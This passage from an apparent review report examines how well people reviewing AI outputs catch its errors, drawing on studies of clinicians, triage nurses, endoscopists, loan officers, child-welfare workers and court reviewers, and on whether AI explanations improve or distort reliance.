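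The gain came mainly from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter, doctors with the assistant did about 8 points worse than those without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, with good reason, because they ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors did on them. A case those doctors got right partly by luck would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would tend to score worse on it even if the assistant had no effect.

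### Accepting too much and accepting too little

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied 59 people who said they were nurses and 9 who said they were physicians. A company that runs paid online panels recruited them, and nobody checked their credentials. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of invented patients and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each one. The recommendation was wrong in 11 cases. After every case, participants learned whether they had been right and gained or lost points.

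Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Those rejections include 26 cases in which the participant ran out of time; without them, the rate is 13%. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by an average of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. So people may have some sense that an answer is doubtful and not act on it, but the averages can't show whether the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it.

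Specialists behaved very differently in another experiment. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists rate 24 images of skin lesions from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating and could adjust their own. The AI was wrong about 5 of the 24 images, and the dermatologists knew that it was about 80% accurate.

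Dermatologists switched to the correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. Across all 5,352 answers, the advice led them to change 142 from wrong to right and 88 from right to wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, but would have been 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

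Part of this reluctance comes from the scoring. The researchers counted any rating between 41 and 60 on the 100-point scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong despite moving in the right direction. In an earlier laboratory study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists who were wrong about a lesion switched to the AI's correct answer 46% of the time.

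The table compares the nurses' and dermatologists' detection and false override rates, calculated from the published counts. For the dermatologists, a wrong AI rating counts as caught if their final answer was right, and a correct rating counts as overridden if their final answer was wrong.

| Participants | AI outputs that were wrong | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly nurses (Choudhury and colleagues) | 52% | 50% | 16% |
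| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 21% | 44% | 30% |

The dermatologists were much less willing to follow the AI, but this didn't make them better at catching its errors. In about half of the cases where the AI was wrong, their own first answer had also been wrong, so keeping it didn't help. Their sensitivity (d′) works out at about 0.4, against about 1.0 for the nurses, though the two tasks are too different for this to be good evidence about the two professions.

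The nurses improved on an AI that was wrong more than half of the time by rejecting some of its recommendations. If they rejected right and wrong recommendations as often as they did in the experiment, and always replaced a rejected wrong answer with the right one, they would improve only on an AI that was wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. If it were wrong in 5%, they would reduce its accuracy from 95% to about 82%. They would presumably reject fewer recommendations from a system that good, but the experiment can't show how many.

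General practitioners (GPs) reviewing skin lesions deferred to AI much more readily than the specialists did. In the online survey *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 GPs raised their accuracy from 74% to 87% when a fictitious AI tool was right, but only 10% of them correctly disagreed when it was wrong. GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong advice. Similarly, the dermatologists with more years in the specialty relied less on AI. Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong advice partly by making them resist advice in general, even when they need it.

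Language models can also give good advice that doctors don't use. In a randomised trial with written cases that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In another reader study, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 brain MRI readings after seeing a language model's answer. The change improved the diagnosis 104 times, a good result overall, but made it worse 24 times.

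### When radiologists and the AI disagree

The only sign of a possible error that the reviewer of a scan routinely gets is a disagreement with the AI, so it matters who tends to be right when they disagree. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, reports that consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. In most of the disagreements where the AI was right, the reader had missed a cancer. Readers at every level of seniority would therefore have been less accurate than the AI alone if they had overridden it at every disagreement, though consultants were right almost as often as the AI in these cases.

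Radiologists did much better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a reader study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. When at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances (88%). But a hospital normally has one person reviewing the output, and one radiologist's disagreement is much weaker evidence than that of five. The result shows that radiologists could see some of the AI's errors, but not how often a single radiologist should override it.

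Radiologists look even better in hospital records. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI system's findings with the radiologists' reports on 650 scans from clinical practice. The two differed on 546 scans (84%), partly because they had to match on the number, size and location of nodules (small spots on the lung). A chest radiologist reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the original report in all but two.

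This result is weaker evidence against the AI than it appears, because a second radiologist's opinion is a weaker test than a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Two radiologists may share the same habits about which nodules are worth reporting. The review also covered only disputed scans, so it would not have found a nodule that both the AI and the first radiologist missed on one of the other 104.

The same gap appears in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, which followed radiologists who had the option of consulting a fracture-detection system. Out of 1,143 cases, the radiologists got 1,067 right with this optional support, slightly fewer than the 1,075 the AI got right alone. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed and missed 37 that they found, but the radiologists raised fewer false alarms.

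Those totals mean that the AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76, for a total of 144. The AI and the radiologists also disagreed in exactly 144 cases, so every error came from a disagreement and they were never both wrong about the same case. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about four or five cases, and people's errors usually overlap with the AI's more than that. It is possible that they shared no errors, but the same pattern would appear if the people who decided the correct answers had counted a case as settled whenever the radiologist and the AI agreed.

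A review can look much better than it is because override records leave out the AI errors that reviewers miss. Suppose radiologists review 10,000 AI outputs, override 200 and turn out to be right in 180 of those cases. They caught 82% of the AI's errors if it was wrong 220 times, but only 20% if it was wrong 900 times. The hospital's override records would be the same either way. To estimate how many errors the radiologists missed, the hospital would have to send a random sample of the scans they didn't dispute to a second radiologist who hadn't seen either answer, or wait to see which patients became ill.

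### Cancers that appear after screening

Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, which come to light after one screening round and before the next. Some of these will be cancers that every reader missed, which makes the MASAI trial in Sweden the best field evidence in this report on errors that nobody disputed. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two readers examine each mammogram.

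Sánchez reports a trial in which breast cancer screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

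MASAI's results are compatible with those of the laboratory studies, which examine what happens when the AI is wrong. A trial counts all patients, and a good system is right for most of them. The trial's results don't show how much the radiologists contributed by correcting the AI, because that would require a comparison with the AI alone.

Many studies don't compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, of which 121 reported benefits. Some of those benefits were only that staff liked the system, and many studies took place in controlled settings. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, four measured what happened to patients. The share of studies reporting benefits is therefore a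 poor guide to how well people review AI.

### Emergency triage

It is hard to find good figures on how often emergency nurses override an AI system's urgency levels, and how often those overrides are right. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of this research by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, says that the effect of these systems on patients and how they fit into nurses' work remain poorly defined.

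The system in three US emergency departments changed how nurses triaged patients. Levin and colleagues report that nurses gave 24% of patients one of the two least urgent levels before the system was introduced and 35% in the six months after, while the share at the middle level fell from 49% to 40%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the system. These field data cover more than 170,000 visits, but they compare one period with another, and the departments introduced the system between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic may also have affected who came in.

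The same shift could have occurred whether nurses accepted every recommendation or overrode one in five. It could also help or harm patients. Sending more people to the fast track saves everyone time if nurses used to put too many at the middle level out of caution, but if the system rates some serious illnesses as less urgent than they are, more people with those illnesses now join the wrong queue.

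*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites Canadian and Australian research in which AI recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments 76% to 92% of the time. If those nurses assessed patients without seeing the AI's answer, they disagreed with it about 8% to 24% of the time. A department whose nurses override only 1% of recommendations might therefore ask why its rate is so much lower. The nurses may have sensibly deferred to a more accurate system in most cases where they would have disagreed, or they may have stopped forming their own view.

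How often clinicians agree with a triage tool depends heavily on the tool. In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, patients used an online symptom checker, and a nurse also judged how urgently they needed care. The checker and the nurse agreed exactly in 471 of 877 cases (54%). The researchers still classed 98% of the checker's assessments as safe, because in many of the mismatches it had advised more urgent care than the nurse did. They treated the nurse's judgement as correct, so the study could not detect the nurse's errors.

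Mount Sinai tested nurses and a model against an independent standard, whether the hospital later admitted each patient. Nurses identified 65% of the admitted patients and the model identified 71%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). But the nurses were making their own forecasts for the study, not reviewing the model's.

Hospitals have no such standard for urgency itself. Suppose the system puts a patient at level 4, and a nurse moves them to level 2 because they look ill. A doctor sees them within minutes and treats an infection before it becomes dangerous. The patient goes home the same evening, so the override may look like a mistake in the records. An override that moves a patient to a less urgent level is easier to check, because if the patient then gets worse in the waiting room, the override was wrong. Judging overrides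 only by outcomes would therefore be unfair to the most alert nurses.

### Does using AI weaken unassisted skill?

A reviewer who can no longer do the task alone has little to check the AI against. The best-known evidence that doctors can lose the ability to work alone comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

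AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises this rate while it is on. In two of the randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the rate rose from 40% to 55% and from 20% to 29%. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their centres began using it routinely. The detection rate in these colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

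Many people attribute this to loss of skill, which fits Bainbridge's prediction about operators who rarely work by hand. Other changes could also have contributed, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, because the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to use AI at random. The mix of patients matters a lot because some groups have far more adenomas than others. In the two randomised trials, the rates without AI were 20% and 40%, a much bigger difference than the six-point fall.

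Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may search less carefully when the boxes are gone, and might return to normal after a reminder or a few days of practice. Lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the fall lasted. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to work regularly with AI and others to work without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided several times over the following months.

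The fall in doctors' unassisted performance also has to be compared with what the AI adds. If the system is always on, patients gain from the higher detection rate and the doctor's unassisted performance matters less. It still matters when the system is down, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, and when it misses an adenoma. In the last case the screen looks the same as when there is nothing to find, so the patient depends on the doctor having searched as carefully as they would have alone.

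## What happens when loan officers and caseworkers review a score?

The evidence on loan officers is harder to interpret than the evidence on doctors. A hospital can order another scan if it doubts a radiologist's override, but a bank cannot find out whether an applicant refused by a loan officer would have repaid. More of the evidence on loan officers, though, comes from real decisions with real money at stake.

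### What a lender's records leave out

Suppose a model would approve 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuse the other 100. An officer refuses 50 of the 900 and approves 20 of the 100. Within a few years the bank will know how many of those 20 defaulted, but it will never know how many of the 50 would have. It therefore can't tell whether the officer showed excellent judgement, because 40 of the 50 would have defaulted, or turned away 45 good customers, because only 5 would have.

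A low default rate is therefore weak evidence that an officer is good at the job, since anyone can achieve one by refusing every applicant who looks doubtful. A bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people its officers refuse, though some of those loans would go bad. Researchers have mostly looked for cheaper methods, such as comparing loan sizes and interest rates instead of refusals, or comparing similar borrowers who happened to go through different procedures.

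Outcomes can also take years to appear. A car loan often runs for more than five years, and the borrower may stop paying in the third. Researchers who can't wait that long instead count late payments, which are a weaker sign of a bad decision than default.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 trade creditors, companies that let their business customers pay for goods later. They all used a scoring service called Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it was to pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider for adjusting the limit and told them to use it to apply their own expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

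The companies had already been departing from the recommendations, but some needed a senior manager's approval. The slider made departing from them easier because it changed the figure in the credit report that the companies had to file. After Credit2B introduced it on 30 November 2018, companies with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, without significantly changing how much they lent in total.

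This design handles the refusal problem quite well. A company that halves a customer's credit limit still finds out whether the customer pays back what they borrow under the lower limit, so the researchers could observe the customers it had marked down as well as those it had marked up. The results were similar when they counted customers who disappeared from the records as refusals.

Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more among companies with the slider, and fewer of their debts went to collection agencies. But the gain came almost entirely from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, the slider made no measurable difference to payment. This fits the override condition, because a supplier's own knowledge is most likely to outweigh the model's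 estimate where the model has little data.

One customer had assured its supplier that it would pay eventually because the supplier had generously allowed 45 days from the start. A model is unlikely to have that information. The example also suggests that if customers pay their most generous supplier first, some of the improvement came from the extra credit itself rather than from the supplier's insight into who would pay.

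Companies with the slider did worse than the others on customers that several suppliers were competing for. Their total orders also grew by 68% more, so they may have knowingly accepted slow payers to win sales, which could be a sensible business decision even though it looks like a mistake in the credit data. The researchers hadn't registered in advance which groups they would compare, so the results for particular groups are less certain than the overall one.

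### Half an hour with the borrower

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Until 2020, its loan officers made the lending decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made them all. The company then brought officers back to make the final decisions. The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. After that, the company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who took the application.

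The researchers compared the actual profit on 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan the AI's would have earned, not counting the cost of the officers' time. The officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

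The AI's profit is hypothetical and depends heavily on assumptions, including that borrowers would have been equally likely to repay on the AI's terms. Officers approved about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with the 127,000 the AI recommended, and charged lower rates. Nearly everyone in the sample repaid the principal, partly because China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy and the company may press a borrower's relatives and business contacts for payment. At such high repayment rates, lending more earns more, so much of the officers' advantage may come from making bigger loans. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test whether officers prevent defaults.

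Privacy rules also stop the company from keeping records of refused applicants. The researchers think this matters little because officers rarely refuse someone the AI has approved, so the missing cases are mostly people whom both turned down. Their absence largely leaves the comparison between the officers and the AI intact, but the records omit any good borrowers whom both wrongly refused.

The differences between loans are more informative than the average. The table shows how much the officers' contribution to profit changed in various circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent. We calculated these figures from the published effects.

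| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Approved in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Approved close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already used | 17.6% | −0.48 |
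| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The officers contributed only 0.21 points on average, so the drop during the busiest hours roughly cancels their contribution. Chen and colleagues attribute that drop to mental fatigue. They interpret requests for data the AI had already processed as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better. They may be right, but officers may also ask for documents when a case looks odd, and odd cases could turn out worse whatever the officer does. The result for shared origins is more convincing because the company assigned applications at random.

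### Random checks and visible reasons

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. An algorithm set borrowers' interest rates, and the platform picked some borrowers at random for a person to verify. Using loan data from 2007 to 2020, the researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The human adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

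A higher rate can cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from risk the algorithm had missed, and concluded that the adjustments mostly reflected missed risk. They think the screeners had the same information as the algorithm but processed it differently. If so, reviewers can improve on a model even without extra information.

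But the screeners probably had more information than that. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes LendingClub staff contacting human resources departments to check that borrowers had the jobs they claimed. Citing a 2010 case study, it also reports that half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out because they didn't respond. Borrowers who got a loan after a check may therefore differ from unchecked borrowers with the same profile. LendingClub also had its own reasons for verifying some borrowers, so the comparison isn't a randomized one.

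In a field experiment with loan officers, published as *The Power of Disagreement*, the business researcher Tian Lu varied whether officers could see the main factors behind an AI's recommendation. Seeing them didn't make officers disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview with Lu, describes the result differently, reporting that officers did better when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

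The useful overrides came mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent, as they would if it gave a long record of punctual repayment as a main reason for refusing a loan. Officers working with the algorithm did better than officers or the algorithm alone, chiefly by approving good borrowers it would have refused, without approving significantly more bad loans. When officers disagreed with it too often, their decisions got worse. Lu gives no figures for these results, so we can learn more from them about which overrides help than about how much a bank would gain.

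### Car loans before and after the pandemic

Most US car buyers who borrow arrange the loan through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders. As at the German banks, each lender's system decides some applications itself and refers the rest to a credit analyst, who judges them independently under the lender's guidelines. Research on these loans therefore compares automatic decisions with analysts' own decisions, which isn't quite the same as testing how well people review a machine's answer.

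Automation does well in normal times. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied a large US car lender that introduced an automated system in 2013 to replace its human underwriters. Khoei (2025) reports in *When Models Fail* that their randomised experiment found the automated loans were more profitable and defaulted less. Chen and colleagues explain that the human underwriters had underpriced loans to win business and coped worse with complicated applications.

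Khoei tested whether this still held once the pandemic began. Because lenders send different kinds of borrower to analysts, Khoei compared similar borrowers who had different chances of getting one. At two carmakers' finance companies, the chance of automatic processing jumped at certain FICO scores. It rose by 16 percentage points at 720 at Nissan, and by 20 and 24 percentage points at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen. A Nissan borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, but was more likely to get an analyst. The comparison covered 179,968 new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022 to borrowers whose scores were within 20 points of a cut-off.

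Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near the cut-offs performed about equally well. Afterwards, automated loans were more likely to default than manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months.

The estimated 14.3-point increase in the default rate applies only to loans for which the cut-off decided who handled them. It can't apply to the average automated loan, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. After allowing for the steady rise in automation with credit scores, crossing a cut-off during the pandemic raised the chance of automatic processing by only about 5.5 percentage points. The estimate therefore corresponds to a gap in default rates of about 0.8 points between all borrowers just above a cut-off and all those just below it. Dividing this gap by the 5.5-point increase in automation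 also magnifies errors. If some other difference between the two groups accounted for 0.2 points of the gap, it would add about 3.6 points to the estimated effect.

Khoei's explanation is that the models had gone out of date. They had been trained on data from years without a shutdown, whereas analysts could see which industries were laying people off. Analysts could also discount credit scores that were inflated because lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments. They responded by lending less, for shorter periods and against a smaller share of the car's value. This was an unusually sudden and visible case of drift. The doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' study mostly failed to notice that their AI system was getting worse. The car-loan analysts had an easier job, since they were judging applications themselves and the pandemic was in the news every day. They might do no better than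 the doctors if a model got worse slowly for reasons that nobody had reported.

Several other things could have contributed to the gap. A borrower who loses a job is more likely to default on a bigger loan, so analysts may have reduced defaults by offering smaller loans rather than by choosing better borrowers. A lender could get much of that benefit by programming its system to cap loan sizes. Interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to manual ones, and Khoei accepts that this may partly explain the extra defaults. Finally, lenders group applicants into price tiers by credit risk. If a tier boundary fell at one of the cut-offs and loan terms there changed during the pandemic, that would affect the gap too.

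These data also leave out refused applicants, because they include only loans that lenders made. If analysts turned more people away during the pandemic, the borrowers they approved would default less, even if most of those they refused would have repaid. Khoei found no meaningful shift in recorded characteristics such as income and employment checks, but an analyst may refuse someone for a reason that isn't in the data.

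Khoei also compared whole lenders. Those that relied entirely on automation did worse after the pandemic began than those that also used analysts, especially on borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. But the two kinds of lender have different customers, and differences between borrowers can produce a similar pattern. Khoei mentions a Chinese study in which online lenders' loans from before the pandemic also deteriorated while bank loans held steady, even though nobody making those loans could have adapted to the pandemic.

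Online lenders to small businesses had the same trouble with their models in March 2020. Review of Finance's *Models behaving badly* explains that they relied strictly on hard data, without the impressions that traditional lenders gather over time. According to Khoei, the models became so unreliable that the lenders reduced or stopped lending. Car lenders that had analysts sent them only modestly more applications, because the analysts were already busy and new ones were hard to hire. A lender that wants human judgement available in case its model drifts has to employ the people beforehand.

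### Child-welfare calls and debt claims

Some reviewers outside lending can check the facts behind a score more easily. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, child-welfare call workers could see families' correct histories and were less likely to follow a score when the tool had miscalculated it. They were especially good at recognising families whose score was too low, and were more likely to send an investigator to them.

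Later decisions suggest that these overrides were sensible. When social workers visited families who had got a middling score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher, they accepted more than half for services. The share of investigated reports that led to no services and didn't involve a family with an open case fell from 63% before the tool was introduced to 56% afterwards, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. Nobody investigated the reports that workers screened out, so, as with refused loan applicants, the figures can't show how many children the workers wrongly left without a visit.

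The facts are even easier to check in debt cases. A US court can rule for a creditor by default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's own staff are often the only people looking for errors. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 of these judgments in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) and found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%.

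The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model to assess whether a case meets each requirement and to quote the relevant passage. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Accuracy was about 5.3 percentage points higher among students with the assistant, a relative gain of 6.0%, and they took 25.9% less time. On whether the debt was too old to sue over, for example, students were right 78% of the time without the assistant and 88% with it, while the assistant alone scored 87%. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

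Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones. But they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right. Checking a quotation against a court filing is quick and usually settles the question.

Court staff might do worse with the assistant than the students did, because the students had up to ten minutes per case. Time and clear instructions may matter as much as AI. The court had granted all 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment in the audit, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. In the experiment, students without AI, who had a checklist and more than an hour's training, correctly rejected 73% of cases with such defects. That percentage is imprecise because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved such a defect.

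### Why some reviewers added value

Most of the reviewers who helped had information the model lacked, from an interview, a call to an employer or a correct case record. The Chinese officers seem to have done worse when they went back over data the AI had already used. This suggests that a lender should have its officers gather new information about applicants instead of re-examining the figures behind the score. Lu's officers are a partial exception, since inconsistencies in the algorithm's reasons helped them.

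The Chinese officers' average gain of about 1,000 yuan per loan has to cover the cost of gathering new information in a 30-minute meeting and writing a report afterwards. A lender making much smaller loans could easily spend more on the meeting than it earned from the officer's judgement.

Officers also need a reason to use what they learn. A large screen in the Chinese lender's meeting room showed how many loans each officer had processed, but at first the lender had no formal policy for judging the quality of their decisions. From July 2024, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After that, officers' notes on business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains in profit, and shared origins did less damage.

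Under the new policy, profit suffered more than before when officers had fallen behind their colleagues, asked for data the AI had already used or worked in the busiest hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on the quality of their decisions. This is plausible, since people who expect to answer for a loan may prefer their own judgement even where the model's is better. But the company also separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, and the researchers had no similar lender without the new policy for comparison.

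Feedback may help too, although none of these studies tested it separately. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study dealt with their customers repeatedly and could see within weeks who was paying late, far sooner than most loan officers can.

### Favouritism and discrimination

Giving officers discretion also lets them favour people they like. When the Chinese officers came from the same place as a borrower, the loans were less profitable than others. This points to favouritism, because useful local knowledge should have made those loans more profitable.

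The researchers could detect this only because the company made the loans and recorded the results. An officer who refuses good applicants because of their sex or ethnicity creates no bad loans. The lender loses the profit it would have made, but that loss never appears in its accounts. Because lenders don't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, favouritism is easier to find than discrimination.

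A lender can still look for discrimination in its override records. Suppose officers approve 10% of the men the model wanted to refuse, but only 4% of the women with the same scores. This wouldn't prove discrimination, because the men may have had better explanations for their poor records, but the lender would know which files to read. Khoei cites research by Howell and colleagues (2024) in which automated underwriting reduced discrimination in lending. Automation won't remove all discrimination, because a model can learn bias from past decisions. Worledge and colleagues found that their assistant's accuracy hardly changed when they gave defendants names associated with a different race or gender, but they didn't test whether the names affected the students.

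Human review can also be unfair even when reviewers aren't prejudiced. Woo and colleagues think LendingClub's screeners raised rates partly out of caution. If so, a reliable borrower whom the platform happened to pick for a check could pay a higher rate than an identical borrower who wasn't checked.

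## Which changes help reviewers catch more errors?

Most of the reviewers who improved on a lender's model had information the model didn't. Redesigning a screen can't supply that information, so many proposals aim to help reviewers make better use of what they already have. Others change which cases people review. A fair test of either kind of proposal has to count false overrides as well as the errors reviewers catch.

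### Explanations

Reviewers are often shown an AI's reasons in the hope that they will reject an answer when the reason for it is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw an AI model's predictions for six patients, and for three of those the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

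Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about 2 points of the 11-point loss, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A clinician can see that the model reacted to the lower left lung and still not know whether the shadow there means pneumonia.

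Adding a written rationale to an AI's recommendation may make it more persuasive without making it more useful. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations with no AI, with a bare recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers report that evaluators complied more when they saw a rationale, but their decisions were no better than with the bare recommendation. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those without, but this figure combines both AI groups, so it can't show how much the rationales added.

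Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the standard was the opinion of four human experts, so an evaluator who spotted a promising idea that the experts disliked would count as wrong.

Two experiments have tested explanations on loan applications, mostly with people who had little or no lending experience. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether applicants were creditworthy from 11 facts, such as income and credit history. Everyone decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Some could also consult explanations on a dashboard, in a scripted chat, or in a chat with a language model.

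| Explanations available | Final accuracy | Took the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Language model chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, but the explanations clearly made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. People who could question a language model gave up nearly nine in ten of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. They also had a worse grasp of which facts the AI relied on than people with the dashboard. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something because it has been explained to them.

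*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation on 288 people who each judged eight loan requests. None of the four raised accuracy significantly in the planned analysis. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would reverse the AI's answer, did better in a later, unplanned analysis, even though participants found them harder to understand. This is weak evidence, but a plausible reason is that counterfactuals may identify a fact the reviewer can check. If the AI refused a loan because the applicant had been in their job for less than a year, an officer can phone the employer and check the date.

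### Reasons a reviewer can check

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors when it makes the answer quicker to verify. An officer can check "The applicant earns €3,200 a month, see the payslip on page 14" in a few seconds, but has nothing to look up for "Stable employment contributed strongly to the score." The assistant for debt judgments in Los Angeles helped law students partly because it quoted the passage in the court file that settled each question. Lu's loan officers also overrode the AI more accurately when they could see its reasons, because some of the reasons contradicted its conclusion.

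Even good references help only reviewers who act on what they find. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. They had to rate whether each source supported the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs only 64.6% of the time. References also cover only what the AI mentioned. A loan officer who checks every citation in a summary can still miss a second mortgage that the summary left out.

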